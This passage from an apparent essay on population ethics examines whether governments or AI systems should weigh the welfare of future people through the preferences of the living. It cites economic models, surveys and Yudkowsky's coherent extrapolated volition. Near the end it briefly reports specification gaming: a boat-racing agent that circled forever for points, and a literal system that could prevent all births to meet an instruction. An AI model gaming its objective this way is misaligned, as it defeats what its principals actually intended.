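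A veto on miserable lives would rule out Misery, but it would not help the hundred people here, because lives at 3 are worth living. To explain what is wrong with Careless, we have to count the 5 points that each of them loses, and a government that counts those losses has gone beyond the wishes of the living.

A presentist's advice also changes within a few weeks. Before the hundred are born, a presentist favours Careless by 30 to 27. After the births, the presentist counts the hundred as well and favours Careful by 827 to 330. If the hundred could vote as soon as they were born, the result would change from 3-0 for Careless to 100-3 for Careful. Anyone who wants those already alive to keep their extra point therefore has a reason to sign the contracts before the births. A necessitarian gives the same advice before and after the births.

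Narrow views protect people less the further in the future they live. Major policies change who is born, so hardly anyone living two centuries from now would exist under both options, and a strict narrow view protects them little more than presentism does.

### Which people an efficiency test compares

Economists face the same question when they ask whether a population is efficient. In an ordinary economy, an outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This test works because the same people exist in every outcome. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2004), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, point out that it fails when people choose how many children to have. If one outcome contains two people with one unit of goods each, and another contains one person with two units, we cannot compare them person by person.

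They therefore propose two tests. Let z and z′ be two feasible outcomes, and let u_i(z) be the utility of person i in z.

- An outcome z is P-efficient if there is no z′ in which u_i(z′) is at least u_i(z) for every potential person, and higher for at least one.
- An outcome z is A-efficient if there is no z′ in which u_i(z′) is at least u_i(z) for every person who lives at some time in both outcomes, and higher for at least one of them.

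The P test (for "populations") includes people who are never born, so unlike the A test (for "alive"), it requires a figure for the utility of never existing. Golosov and colleagues take no position on what that figure should be or which test is right.

They illustrate the difference with an economy that can support either one person with one unit of goods or two people with half a unit each. The one-person outcome passes both tests, because the person who exists either way would lose half a unit if the second person were added. The two-person outcome passes the P test if never existing counts as zero, since the second person would lose by not being born. It fails the A test because that test leaves out the second person, who exists in only one of the outcomes, and the first person would gain half a unit in the one-person outcome.

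"Alive" in A-efficiency includes people who have yet to be born, provided that they will be born in both outcomes, so the test is not a form of presentism. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, who use the two tests in later work, also describe it as a comparison of people alive in both allocations.

*Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, a set of slides by Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), includes an example that shows why this matters. A parent has 100 units of goods to divide between herself and her children, and raising each child takes 24 units. Each person's satisfaction is the square root of what they consume, and the parent's utility is her own satisfaction plus her children's.

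| Children | Consumption per person, shared equally | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 12.33 |
| 2 | 17.33 | 12.49 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.58 |

The parent, the only person alive at the start, would most like two children. If only her utility counted, having one child would be inefficient. But having one child passes the A test, because the first child exists in both outcomes and would lose more than half of its consumption if a sibling were born. The parent could protect the first child's 38 units and still have a second, but then she would have less utility than with one child. The A test can therefore count a loss to a child not yet born as a reason against a change that everyone alive wants.

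Golosov and colleagues also define sequential P-efficiency, which is much closer to presentism. It first makes the initial generation as well off as possible, in the Pareto sense, and considers later generations only when earlier ones are indifferent. The next table applies all three tests to the report's choices. It assumes that each person's utility is their own welfare and that never existing has a utility of zero.

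| Choice | P-efficient | A-efficient | Sequentially P-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small and Large | Small | Small |
| 2, different hundreds | Careful and Careless | Careless | Careless |
| 2, same hundred | Careful and Careless | Careful and Careless | Careless |
| 3 | Small and Misery | Misery | Misery |

A-efficiency treats Choice 2 as a strict narrow view would. It rejects Careful when the two options contain different hundreds, but not when they contain the same hundred. Even then, it doesn't recommend Careful, because a Pareto test cannot weigh 500 points for the hundred against 3 points for the living. It also shares a strict narrow view's defect in Choice 3, where it rejects Small because the people with bad lives exist in only one of the options.

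P-efficiency does count those people, but it rules out very little. Golosov and colleagues prove that an alternative can't be P-superior to an outcome if it leaves out anyone who lives in that outcome, provided that never existing is worse than every life in the outcome and the unborn are indifferent to what happens to everyone else. In one of their examples, a parent has two children, and one child takes everything the other earns. That outcome is P-efficient because any change would take something from the exploiter.

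The A test can also reject every option, as it would in Parfit's case of Tom, Dick and Harry. Each outcome there shares one person with the next, and leaves that person twenty years worse off than the next outcome would. A technical appendix to Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), the published version of *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proves that some A-efficient outcome generically exists, so failures like this one depend on special figures.

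If the present-preference rule adds up utilities and has a unique winner, that winner is A-efficient. Everyone alive now exists in every option, so an A-superior alternative could not make any of them worse off. Its sum would be at least as high, and the winner would not be unique. A government could therefore truthfully call its choice efficient after consulting only the living, even if it chose Careless and the same hundred people would exist either way. An A-efficient option need not be the winner, however, as the parent with one child shows.

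### Parents who care about their children

In the table of efficient outcomes, people care only about themselves. The economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker built a well-known model of fertility in which parents care about their children. If each person has one child, a simple version is:

U_0 = u_0 + β × U_1

Here u_0 is the parent's satisfaction from their own consumption, U_1 is the child's total utility, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. In the full model, the weight also depends on the number of children. Since the child's utility includes the grandchild's, and so on, the parent cares indirectly about every later generation.

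Suppose everyone can earn 100 units of goods, raising a child takes 19 of the parent's units, and satisfaction is again the square root of consumption. If we look only one generation ahead, a parent without children gets 10, and a parent with one child gets 9 + 10β. The parent has the child only if β is above 0.1. At β = 0.05, the parent decides against having a child whose life would have had a value of 10, to avoid a net loss of half a point. This choice passes both the A test and the P test, because having the child would make the parent worse off.

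The weight β has the same role for a parent's own children as Ines's weight has for the hundred. Golosov and colleagues say that people who are never born enter the A comparison only through the weight that existing parents or other relatives give them. If none of these relatives cares about a child who is never born, that child does not affect the comparison.

They prove that when families behave as Barro and Becker assume, the resulting population is efficient in all three senses. One reason is that the parent's utility includes the child's utility as the child would measure it, so the child does not want to undo the parent's plans for later generations. The outcome is the one each family's founder prefers. The theorem also assumes that satisfaction never falls below zero, so the model cannot describe a choice like Misery.

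Families do not always agree so well. In an example from the slides, Golosov and colleagues imagine a parent who would enjoy seeing a child consume ordinary goods but would get nothing from seeing it consume drugs. The child would prefer drugs and spend everything on them. Knowing this, the parent stays childless. Both would be better off if the child existed and bought ordinary goods, but the child cannot commit to that before it is born. The parent cares about the child's life but judges it by a standard the child would reject. The present-preference rule likewise relies on living people's ideas about what would be good for future people.

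A founder with enough control over the family's money does not need the descendants' agreement. The founder can set up a trust that pays descendants only if they follow the founder's plan and leaves the rest with nothing to live on. Golosov and colleagues show that this arrangement also leads to an efficient outcome, whatever the descendants would have chosen for themselves.

Love within families does not protect other families' children either. The theorem assumes that one family's decisions have no direct effect on another's welfare, which is not true of pollution. A couple may care greatly about their own children and still ignore the pollution those children will impose on everyone else. In the slides, Golosov and colleagues find that an efficient policy would tax births as well as pollution, because a pollution tax corrects each person's wasteful consumption but not the extra pollution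 from additional people.

### The dispute over the discount rate

If β is 0.5, a grandchild's satisfaction has a quarter of the weight of the parent's own, and a great-grandchild's has an eighth. Governments do something similar when they use a social discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, gives figures for the 10 per cent rate that American federal agencies then had to use. At that rate, a benefit fifty years away counted for less than a hundredth of the same benefit today, and one a century away for less than a ten-thousandth.

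Some reasons for discounting do not depend on caring less about later people. Money a government spends today could have earned a return elsewhere, and an extra dollar may do less for future people if they are richer. The ethical dispute is about whether a government should also discount because its citizens would rather have benefits sooner.

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou called government "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens", and wanted it to protect natural resources from reckless use. By the 1950s many economists had moved towards taking people's preferences as given. Otto Eckstein argued in 1957 that the discount rate should follow from the preferences of living consumers. Stephen Marglin went further in 1963, according to Robinson, rejecting Pigou's position as "authoritarian" and holding that in a democracy, public policy must rely only on individuals'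 own time preferences.

Pigou objected both to people's impatience about their own future and to their preference for themselves over their descendants. A presentist can agree with him about the impatience. If a thirty-year-old saves too little and will be poor at seventy, a government that makes her save more is serving the interests of someone alive now. But a presentist has no such reason to save a forest for people living in 150 years. A government that saves it for their sake has to count their interests directly.

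Marglin's charge is stronger in the first case than in the second. Overriding the thirty-year-old is paternalistic because both the money and the old age are hers. Robinson points out that this argument from liberty is irrelevant when a decision mostly affects people other than those making it. Ines, Omar and Lena may spend their own points as they like, but in the altered Choice 2 they gain 3 points by taking 500 from people who will exist anyway.

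John Rawls replied that a democrat need not think the majority is right. A citizen can accept an election and still argue that the result is unjust, or even protest it through civil disobedience, as long as they do not try to replace democracy. He added that a decision about saving for future generations is more open to question because the injured parties are absent.

Marglin's side also had a reason to resist Pigou's. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a society should save if it added up everyone's utility and gave every generation equal weight. The answer was far more than anyone would normally suggest, so some economists have defended time preference as a way to reduce the sacrifice. Parfit thought this misstated the real belief. If we think no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, we should say so and limit the sacrifice directly.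 A discount rate makes a catastrophe in 300 years count for almost nothing, even when preventing it would be cheap.

Even Marglin and Eckstein recommended basing the discount rate on both market prices and evidence from politics, rather than on the market alone. They argued that people have one set of preferences as private savers and another as citizens, and that as citizens they would choose a lower rate for public projects. A government that relies only on present citizens' preferences still has to choose which ones to follow, and that choice may determine how much of the forest survives.

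### Giving later generations weight of their own

Parents' concern for their children can fail badly to protect later generations, as Farhi and Werning (2007) show in *Inequality and Social Discounting*. In their model, parents care about their children, and each person's need to consume varies over time in a way that only that person can observe. If a planner cares only about the first generation's welfare, the efficient plan lets inequality grow without limit, and everyone's consumption eventually shrinks towards zero.

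The planner cannot give more to everyone who claims to need it, because people could lie. One way to discourage lying is to let a family have more now in return for less later. The first generation accepts this trade because it gives its descendants less weight than itself. But each generation starts with what the previous one left it, so the effects of good and bad luck build up across generations.

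In *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* (Farhi and Werning, 2005), an earlier version, the planner instead gives later generations some weight of their own. Consumption then tends to move back towards the average, and nobody is trapped in misery. The planner can achieve this by taxing inheritance progressively, so that fortunate parents pay higher rates on what they leave to their children.

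A case with two generations shows how the extra weight lowers the discount rate. If the parent's utility is u_0 + βu_1 and the planner adds the child's own utility with a weight of α, the planner maximises:

u_0 + (β + α) × u_1

If β is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the child's satisfaction counts for 0.7 instead of 0.5. It enters the sum once because the parent cares about the child and again because the planner does. This is the double counting that worried Dworkin, but the two weights add up to less than the full weight the planner gives the parent. If α is zero, the child counts only through the parent's concern, and the planner follows a present-preference rule.

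The model shows that concern passed from parent to child can leave distant generations with very little, even when every generation cares about the next. It does not predict that real families will end up with nothing, because no government controls its economy as this planner does.

### Concern that weakens over time

The present-preference rule also gives distant generations little protection if, as Gabriel suggests, living people care less about people further in the future. Researchers could use surveys and studies of behavior to test whether they do and how quickly their concern fades.

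If he is right, whether the living choose Misery can depend on when the miserable people would live. Suppose the living put a combined weight of 0.1 on the welfare of the next generation, and the weight halves with each generation after that. They choose Misery if the weight is below 0.015. If the hundred miserable people would live in the third generation, the weight is 0.025, so the living choose Small. If the hundred would live in the fourth, the weight is 0.0125, so the living choose Misery, even though the hundred would suffer just as much. In Choice 2, the living switch from Careful to Careless when the weight falls below 0.006, which happens in the sixth generation.

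At this rate of decline, the living would give only limited weight to even an endless future. Suppose a policy gave one extra point to each of a hundred people in every later generation. The living would value the first generation's benefits at 10 points, the second's at 5 and the third's at 2.5. The total would never exceed 20, however long humanity lasted, so the living would refuse the policy if it took 21 points from them altogether.

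To support counting future people for their own sake, Gabriel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that "people matter equally regardless of their temporal location". A necessitarian can agree that dates make no difference. If someone will exist in the year 3000 whatever we do, their welfare counts as much as that of a baby due next month. But almost nobody living in 3000 will meet that condition, because our choices affect who is born. The procreation asymmetry covers more people. If we cause Zeke to exist in 3000, he can complain about his sixty years of suffering even though he would never have lived if we had chosen differently.

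## What people say and show they want for future populations

Before asking how quickly concern fades with time, we need to know whether living people want any more people to exist besides their own children and grandchildren. Psychologists and economists have only recently begun to study this, mostly through online surveys about imaginary worlds.

### Adding one person

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people in the United States. Two of the experiments tested Narveson's claim that we are neutral about making happy people. In the first, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one additional extremely happy person or one additional extremely unhappy person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally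 good) to 7 (much better).

The average rating was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one. These are about equally far from the neutral rating of 4, so on average participants were not neutral about happy lives and did not accept the procreation asymmetry.

In the second experiment, 369 people showed the same symmetry whether the imagined world started out empty or already held ten billion people. But they judged that adding a happy person improved the empty world more (5.64) than the populated one (4.74). The simple model of the present-preference rule does not allow for this difference, because in it a newcomer's welfare matters equally however many people already exist.

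Participants may not have been judging what the researchers wanted them to judge. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* says it is very hard to get people to think only about the value of a life for the person created, and not about parents or society. For example, a happy new person might cheer up a million people whose lives are neutral. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, reviewer Stijn Bruers expresses only weak confidence in the result and expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. A simpler question also drew weaker support. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

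Averages also hide disagreement between people. In *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), Spears concludes that many participants, though not all, could prefer a larger population of people with good lives if average well-being fell little or not at all. Caviola and colleagues give the percentages from one of his studies, in which people ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more". When everyone had an excellent life, 46 per cent thought the larger population better, compared with 35 per cent when lives were merely good. When lives were bad, 69 per cent preferred the smaller population. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so they may have doubted that so many people could live well. But if the participants voted, the larger population of good lives would fall well short of a majority, even though it might win if we added up how strongly people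 felt.

In a later study, Spears asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Caviola and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of participants thought the chance of a life full of happiness and the chance of a life full of suffering were both relevant. Only 15 per cent thought that suffering alone was relevant. Spears takes this to show that few people support the asymmetry. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. The word "relevant" is also broad. On Pummer's view, for example, a child's happiness is relevant even though it never requires anyone to create the child.

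### Totals, averages and sheer numbers

In the simple model, a living person's concern for newcomers depends only on the newcomers' total welfare. Caviola and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 427 people to choose between 4,000 people at level 60 and 6,000 people at level 40. Both totals are 240,000, so the model predicts indifference. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier population. Their average answer was 2.28 on a scale where 1 was a strong preference for that population and 4 was no preference. Across this group and another that compared unhappy populations, only 47 per cent realised that the totals were equal. However, the participants who got all the arithmetic right gave the same pattern of answers.

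People care about more than average welfare. When 213 participants compared 1,000 people at welfare level 100 with 100,000 people at level 90, they leaned towards the larger population. They were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at level 70, and preferred the original thousand when it was at level 50. They still preferred the thousand when the alternative was a billion people at level 50, whose total welfare is 500,000 times as great. Even a weak concern for total welfare, if it were linear, would lead people to prefer the billion. A concern that levels off as the total grows could explain indifference, but not a preference for the thousand.

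A British survey found a similar preference for fewer, better lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that 69 per cent of 198 people preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. Once people were living to 150, respondents began to prefer adding more people to extending lives further.

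Concern for average welfare can lead people to prefer populations with more total suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked some participants to imagine a thousand people at a welfare level of -100, defined as the worst suffering imaginable, and asked whether it would be better if another thousand people existed at -90. Participants tended to prefer the larger population, though the extra people would add a vast amount of suffering while raising the average. Yet when asked in general terms whether it is good for unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than average, the same group said it was bad. About a third of them contradicted their own earlier answers. A government following the present-preference rule would therefore create the extra thousand if it asked about the specific case, but not if it asked about the general principle.

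In another experiment, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. In each pair, one civilisation was ten times the size of the other, and everyone in both was equally happy, equally unhappy or exactly neutral. Ratings above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

| Sizes compared | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
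|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred a happy civilisation of ten thousand people to one of a thousand, but preferred one of a billion to one of ten billion. The median ideal size they named was 1.5 million. Some of them worried about crowding even though the researchers had ruled it out. They may also have assumed that other humans lived elsewhere, which the instructions left open, so we cannot conclude that Americans want the human race to shrink to 1.5 million.

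The column for neutral lives suggests that people care about population size apart from welfare. A neutral civilisation has zero total welfare at any size, but participants preferred ten thousand neutral people to a thousand, and a billion to ten billion. A better model would need a separate term for the number of people.

### Misery against happiness

Caviola and colleagues also asked what share of a population must be happy for its existence to be better than its nonexistence. If the happy people always felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people as if they were being tortured, the average answer was about 75 per cent, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Torture may be more intense than falling in love. In a follow-up with 139 people, the researchers described the happiness and the suffering as mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average answer fell to about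 62 per cent, or roughly one and a half happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, so many participants gave happiness and suffering equal weight.

People seem to demand much more happiness before they would act. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a survey in which people would push a button to create a new world only if it had about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The center campaigns to prioritize reducing suffering, but an older pilot study, described by Caviola and colleagues, found similar reluctance. Its 14 participants could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of intense pleasure. All of them refused, and 13 said no number of happy people would change their minds. They may have objected to hurting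 someone rather than to the outcome.

The ratio used changes which option wins in Choice 3, where the living gain three points by creating a hundred people at -2. Suppose the living put a combined weight of 0.01 on newcomers' happiness. If they weigh misery equally, as the ratings for adding one person suggest, Misery wins by 31 to 30. If they weigh misery one and a half times as heavily, that weight is 0.015, and the two options tie at 30. If they weigh it three times as heavily, Misery scores 33 - 6 = 27 and loses. We cannot tell from the studies which ratio to use, because each ratio came from a different kind of question.

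### How bad extinction would be

Surveys about extinction ask about the end of humanity, which most people find easier to picture than a population at level 70. In Schubert and colleagues' American sample, 78 per cent said extinction would be bad. But a presentist would also call it bad, because it would kill everyone now alive.

The researchers borrowed a thought experiment from Parfit to separate the deaths from the loss of the future. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked these from best to worst in that order then said whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Anyone who picks the second difference must think that extinction is bad for some reason beyond the number of deaths. Other participants answered altered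 versions. The table gives the share who picked the second difference.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the basic version, only about one in five people thought extinction uniquely bad. The share was higher in every other version, but it was a clear majority in both samples only when the question promised a utopia. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37 per cent in the basic version to 77 per cent in the utopia version. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, large majorities thought extinction uniquely bad in both versions.

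British people can care about future generations and still fall outside the 23 per cent, so that figure doesn't measure how many of them care. Suppose someone weighs all deaths equally and counts the loss of humanity's future as a further harm. The first difference is the deaths of 80 per cent of people, and the second is the deaths of the other 20 per cent plus the loss of the future. This person will judge the second difference greater only if losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60 per cent of everyone alive, or about five billion people. Someone who thinks losing the future is as bad as four billion deaths will choose the first difference and look like a presentist. The experiment still counts against the idea that most people already reason as total utilitarians who expect a long and happy future, since such utilitarians would find the second difference far greater.

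Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed Americans and Chinese people between 2022 and 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In both countries, a little under 70 per cent said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 6 and 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, people thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering, and worse if it was painful.

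The priority Americans gave to preventing human extinction depended heavily on the question. In a sample of 185, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another 251 ranked it among eight public issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In early 2023, Coleman and colleagues also asked two larger American samples to divide limited resources between extinction risks and current problems, on a scale from -3 to 3. Participants given no special prompt leaned slightly towards extinction risks in January (0.54) and slightly away from them in March (-0.68). The January participants had just considered a scenario in which everyone dies, so a government surveying its citizens could get either answer by changing what it asked first.

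### Why the living may need successors

When Americans rated reasons why human extinction would be bad, the strongest included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Someone can care about human progress without thinking that each additional happy life makes the world better. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed this idea in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means other people living on after we die.

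Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and humanity slowly dies out, although no one dies early. He expects many people would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher whose work will take sixty years to produce a treatment would have little reason to continue. A novelist or historian might also find the work less worthwhile, because it belongs to a tradition that is about to end. If Scheffler is right, much of what we value now depends on people who do not exist yet, most of whom will be strangers to us.

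This gives living people a reason to want successors, but not necessarily as many as possible. Suppose each of the three living people gains three points if anyone comes after them, and otherwise cares only about their own life. In Choice 1, Large gives each of them 9 + 3 = 12 points, compared with 10 for Small, so all three want Large. They would want it just as much if it created ten people instead of a hundred. In Choice 2, both options provide successors, so the living choose Careless, which leaves those successors at 3 points instead of 8. In Choice 3, they choose Misery because it gives each of them 14 points instead of 10, unless their own projects depend on their successors flourishing. Scheffler's researcher wants patients to benefit from the treatment, which suggests that many projects do depend on this.

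When Caviola and colleagues asked participants for the ideal size of a civilisation of unhappy people, the median answer was 100, even though zero would have prevented all the suffering. The researchers suggest that people may value humanity's continued existence for its own sake.

If Ines's work becomes less worthwhile for her when humanity has no future, a presentist can count that loss too. Scheffler's argument may therefore support humanity's survival under both presentism and the present-preference rule. The two views differ when someone wants humanity to continue even though this would add nothing to their own life.

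Scheffler's argument also rests on a prediction about how people would feel, which the surveys do not test directly. The closest test is the sterility version, in which nobody dies early. Even there, 53 per cent of the British participants and 71 per cent of the Americans who answered the follow-up did not think the final step to extinction was the greater loss. People know that humanity will end some day, and most of them carry on with their work. Perhaps a few more centuries are enough to sustain their projects, in which case their stake in humanity's survival is little evidence of what they want for the year 100,000.

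### Birth rates and public budgets

People's behaviour might be better evidence of what they want for future populations than their answers to strange questions. In a 2026 online dispute about when to launch superintelligence, one side cited falling birth rates and low spending on the far future as signs that people care little about future populations. The other side cited long-range policies on climate and nuclear waste as signs that they do care.

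A couple's decision about children reflects much more than their concern for the child. The parent in the earlier example earns 100 units and gives up 19 to raise a child. She has the child if the weight she puts on the child's life is above 0.1. If housing and childcare become more expensive and the cost rises to 36 units, the weight must be above 0.2. A parent with a weight of 0.15 would have a child at the old cost but not at the new one, even though she cares as much as before.

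Birth rates are even weaker evidence of how many people someone wants there to be in the world. A woman who strongly wants humanity to continue may still choose to have no children, because her own child would not determine whether it does. A man may want four children because he loves family life and still think the world has too many people. Surveys of fertility preferences don't measure views about population size either. For example, *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important* used the question "How many children would you like to have?" and another about whether people with children are happier than people without them, but neither is about how many people should exist.

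Low spending on preventing extinction is also weak evidence of indifference. Schubert and colleagues note that reducing such risks is a public good, so people benefit whether or not they pay and have a reason to let others pay. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American in their survey thought society spent 2 per cent of global income on reducing extinction risks and wanted it to spend 11 per cent. These answers suggest that actual budgets do not simply reflect what people would choose for society as a whole, although it is easy to favour high spending in a survey, where respondents don't have to pay for it.

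Long-range policy shows concern for later people, but mostly for how well they live. Burying nuclear waste so that it stays sealed for centuries protects whoever lives nearby. Someone who wanted the population to fall to 1.5 million would still not want the waste to poison the people who remained. This kind of concern matters in Choice 2, where a hundred people will live either way, but it need not lead anyone to pick Large in Choice 1. Climate policy is harder to interpret, because a warmer Earth may support fewer people as well as make their lives worse. Climate policy also benefits people who are already alive, so a voter can support it without caring about anyone born after 2100.

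We can't isolate a preference about population size from people's family decisions or from public budgets. To do that, we would need a case in which people gave something up to change the number of future people, while their own families and everyone's quality of life stayed the same.

### What the answers can estimate

The sign of people's weights is the easiest part to estimate. On average, the Americans in these experiments wanted happy people to exist and miserable people not to, so their weights on newcomers' welfare were mostly positive. But we can't predict a vote from a positive average, and in Spears's study most people did not prefer the larger population of good lives. The small minority who would welcome extinction may have negative weights, or may want to spare future people suffering. Those are different preferences, even if both lead people to choose Small in Choice 1.

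The data also suggest that concern does not grow in proportion to numbers, and that a very large population can seem worse than a large one. We can use the neutral civilisations to separate concern for welfare from concern about numbers. Making everyone happy instead of neutral raised support for the larger population by 0.47 points in the smallest comparison and 0.23 in the largest. Making everyone unhappy instead of neutral lowered it by 1.61 and 1.16 points. On this crude measure, misery had three to five times as much effect as happiness, and both effects weakened as the populations grew.

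But points on a rating scale are not units of welfare, and participants may have struggled to tell a billion people from ten billion. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Such flat responses could reflect what people want, or only the difficulty of imagining large numbers. When the researchers asked participants to think carefully instead of following their first reaction, their answers moved closer to tracking total welfare, at least for happy populations, which suggests that some of the pattern comes from how people answer the question.

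The size of the weights remains almost entirely unknown, because participants in these experiments chose between civilisations they would never live in and did not have to give up any of their own welfare for newcomers. The closest measure of what people would give up is the wish to spend 11 per cent of global income, but that money would also protect the respondents and their families from being killed.

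Even a survey that asked people to make real sacrifices might miss weights that matter. Suppose that, as in Choice 1, a policy takes three points in total from the living and creates people with 800 points of welfare. If each of eight billion people has a weight of one trillionth, their combined weight is 0.008, more than twice the threshold of 0.00375. The rule would then create the new people, although no survey could distinguish a trillionth from zero. If instead every living person had to lose a full point to create those people, trillionths would be far too small, and the rule would create them only if the living cared enough to notice it in themselves.

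None of these experiments varied how far in the future the new people would live while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show whether concern halves with each generation, fades more slowly or hardly fades at all. Nearly all the participants were American or British adults answering online, and the Chinese sample of 143 people answered questions about extinction, not about how many people should exist.

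## Instructions, informed wishes and idealised preferences

Surveys record what people want now, including wishes that rest on mistakes or that they would drop after some thought. Gabriel lists several things an AI system could follow, from literal instructions to informed preferences. Each can lead to a different future population, even when the system serves the same person.

### From instructions to informed wishes

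Suppose Ines is the only principal of a system that will settle how many people live after her. She tells it to make sure that nobody born in the next century has a life worse than nothing. A system that takes her literally can comply by preventing all births. Her instruction also does not settle Choice 1, because nobody is below zero in either Small or Large. Gabriel's example of literalism is a system trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled forever, scoring well, and never finished the race. If an instruction does not mention population size, a literal system can pick whatever size makes the rest of the task easiest.

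A system that followed Ines's intention would know that she did not mean to end humanity, but her intention might still give it no guidance in Choice 1. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans, which are usually partial, with details to fill in later. Few people have any plan for how many humans should be alive in 2300. If Ines has none, the system would have to rely on something else, such as her preferences or a moral theory.

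If it infers her preferences from her behaviour, any behaviour will fit many different sets of goals. Ines may once have refused to give up a point of her own welfare to add 50 points to other people's. The weight she gives their welfare is then probably below 0.02. Her refusal fits both a weight of zero, with which she would choose Small, and a weight of 0.01, with which she would choose Large. Gabriel adds that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people face in real life, and hardly anyone ever chooses between populations. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little hope may reconcile themselves to having little. Similarly, people who grew up expecting humanity to end soon might have stopped wanting it to continue.

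Gabriel's next option is what people would want if they were rational and informed. Suppose Ines and Omar each have a weight of 0.01 and Lena has zero, but Omar wrongly believes that the hundred people in Large will live at -2. He expects a utility of 9 - 2 = 7 from Large, so he votes with Lena for Small, which wins 2 to 1. Once he learns that the hundred will live at 8, he expects 9 + 8 = 17 from Large and switches his vote, so Large wins 2 to 1.

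Better information doesn't change Lena's vote, because she already knows how well the hundred would live and doesn't care. Gabriel, following David Hume, argues that someone can want anything at all while having all the facts and reasoning well about how to get what they want. So three selfish people who know exactly how bad the lives in Misery are will still choose Misery.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

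Other proposals would let reflection change people's aims as well as their beliefs. The best known is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay by the AI researcher Yudkowsky on what goal to give a superintelligent system. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A.

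The system he proposes would work out humankind's volition on much harder questions by predicting what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we ...", and had developed further in one another's company. Each of these conditions could change a person's wishes about future populations. With more knowledge, Omar would drop his false belief about the hundred. With more time to think, survey participants whose answers contradict their own general principles might notice the contradiction and revise either the answers or the principles.

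The part about the people we wish we were departs furthest from people's present preferences. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a moral reason, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, the system could ignore a man's wish to keep newcomers out if it came from ill will that he was ashamed of. If he was content with his ill will, and would remain so, this part of the process would leave the wish in place. Harsanyi's filter for malicious preferences would remove the wish in both cases.

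This process draws on the wishes of, in Yudkowsky's words, "those billions now in existence". The programmers get no more say than anyone else, and the unborn get none. Yet he also values the trillions or more people who might live later, and writes that their lives might seem to far outweigh those of the six billion then alive. He would consult the living because he thinks at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to them, since they will create or become the minds that later rethink those decisions.

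He also presents extrapolation as a starting point, not a permanent government. The system's task is to find out what humanity would want to set up, which might be a constitution, another AI system or nothing at all. People might set up a system that picked Large in Choice 1 if reflection led them to the total view, or one that picked Small if it led them to presentism. They might also settle on a rule that isn't part of any theory of population, such as leaving each generation to decide its own size. In every case, the system would have consulted the same people, and the hundred would have had no say.

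### When reflective people still disagree

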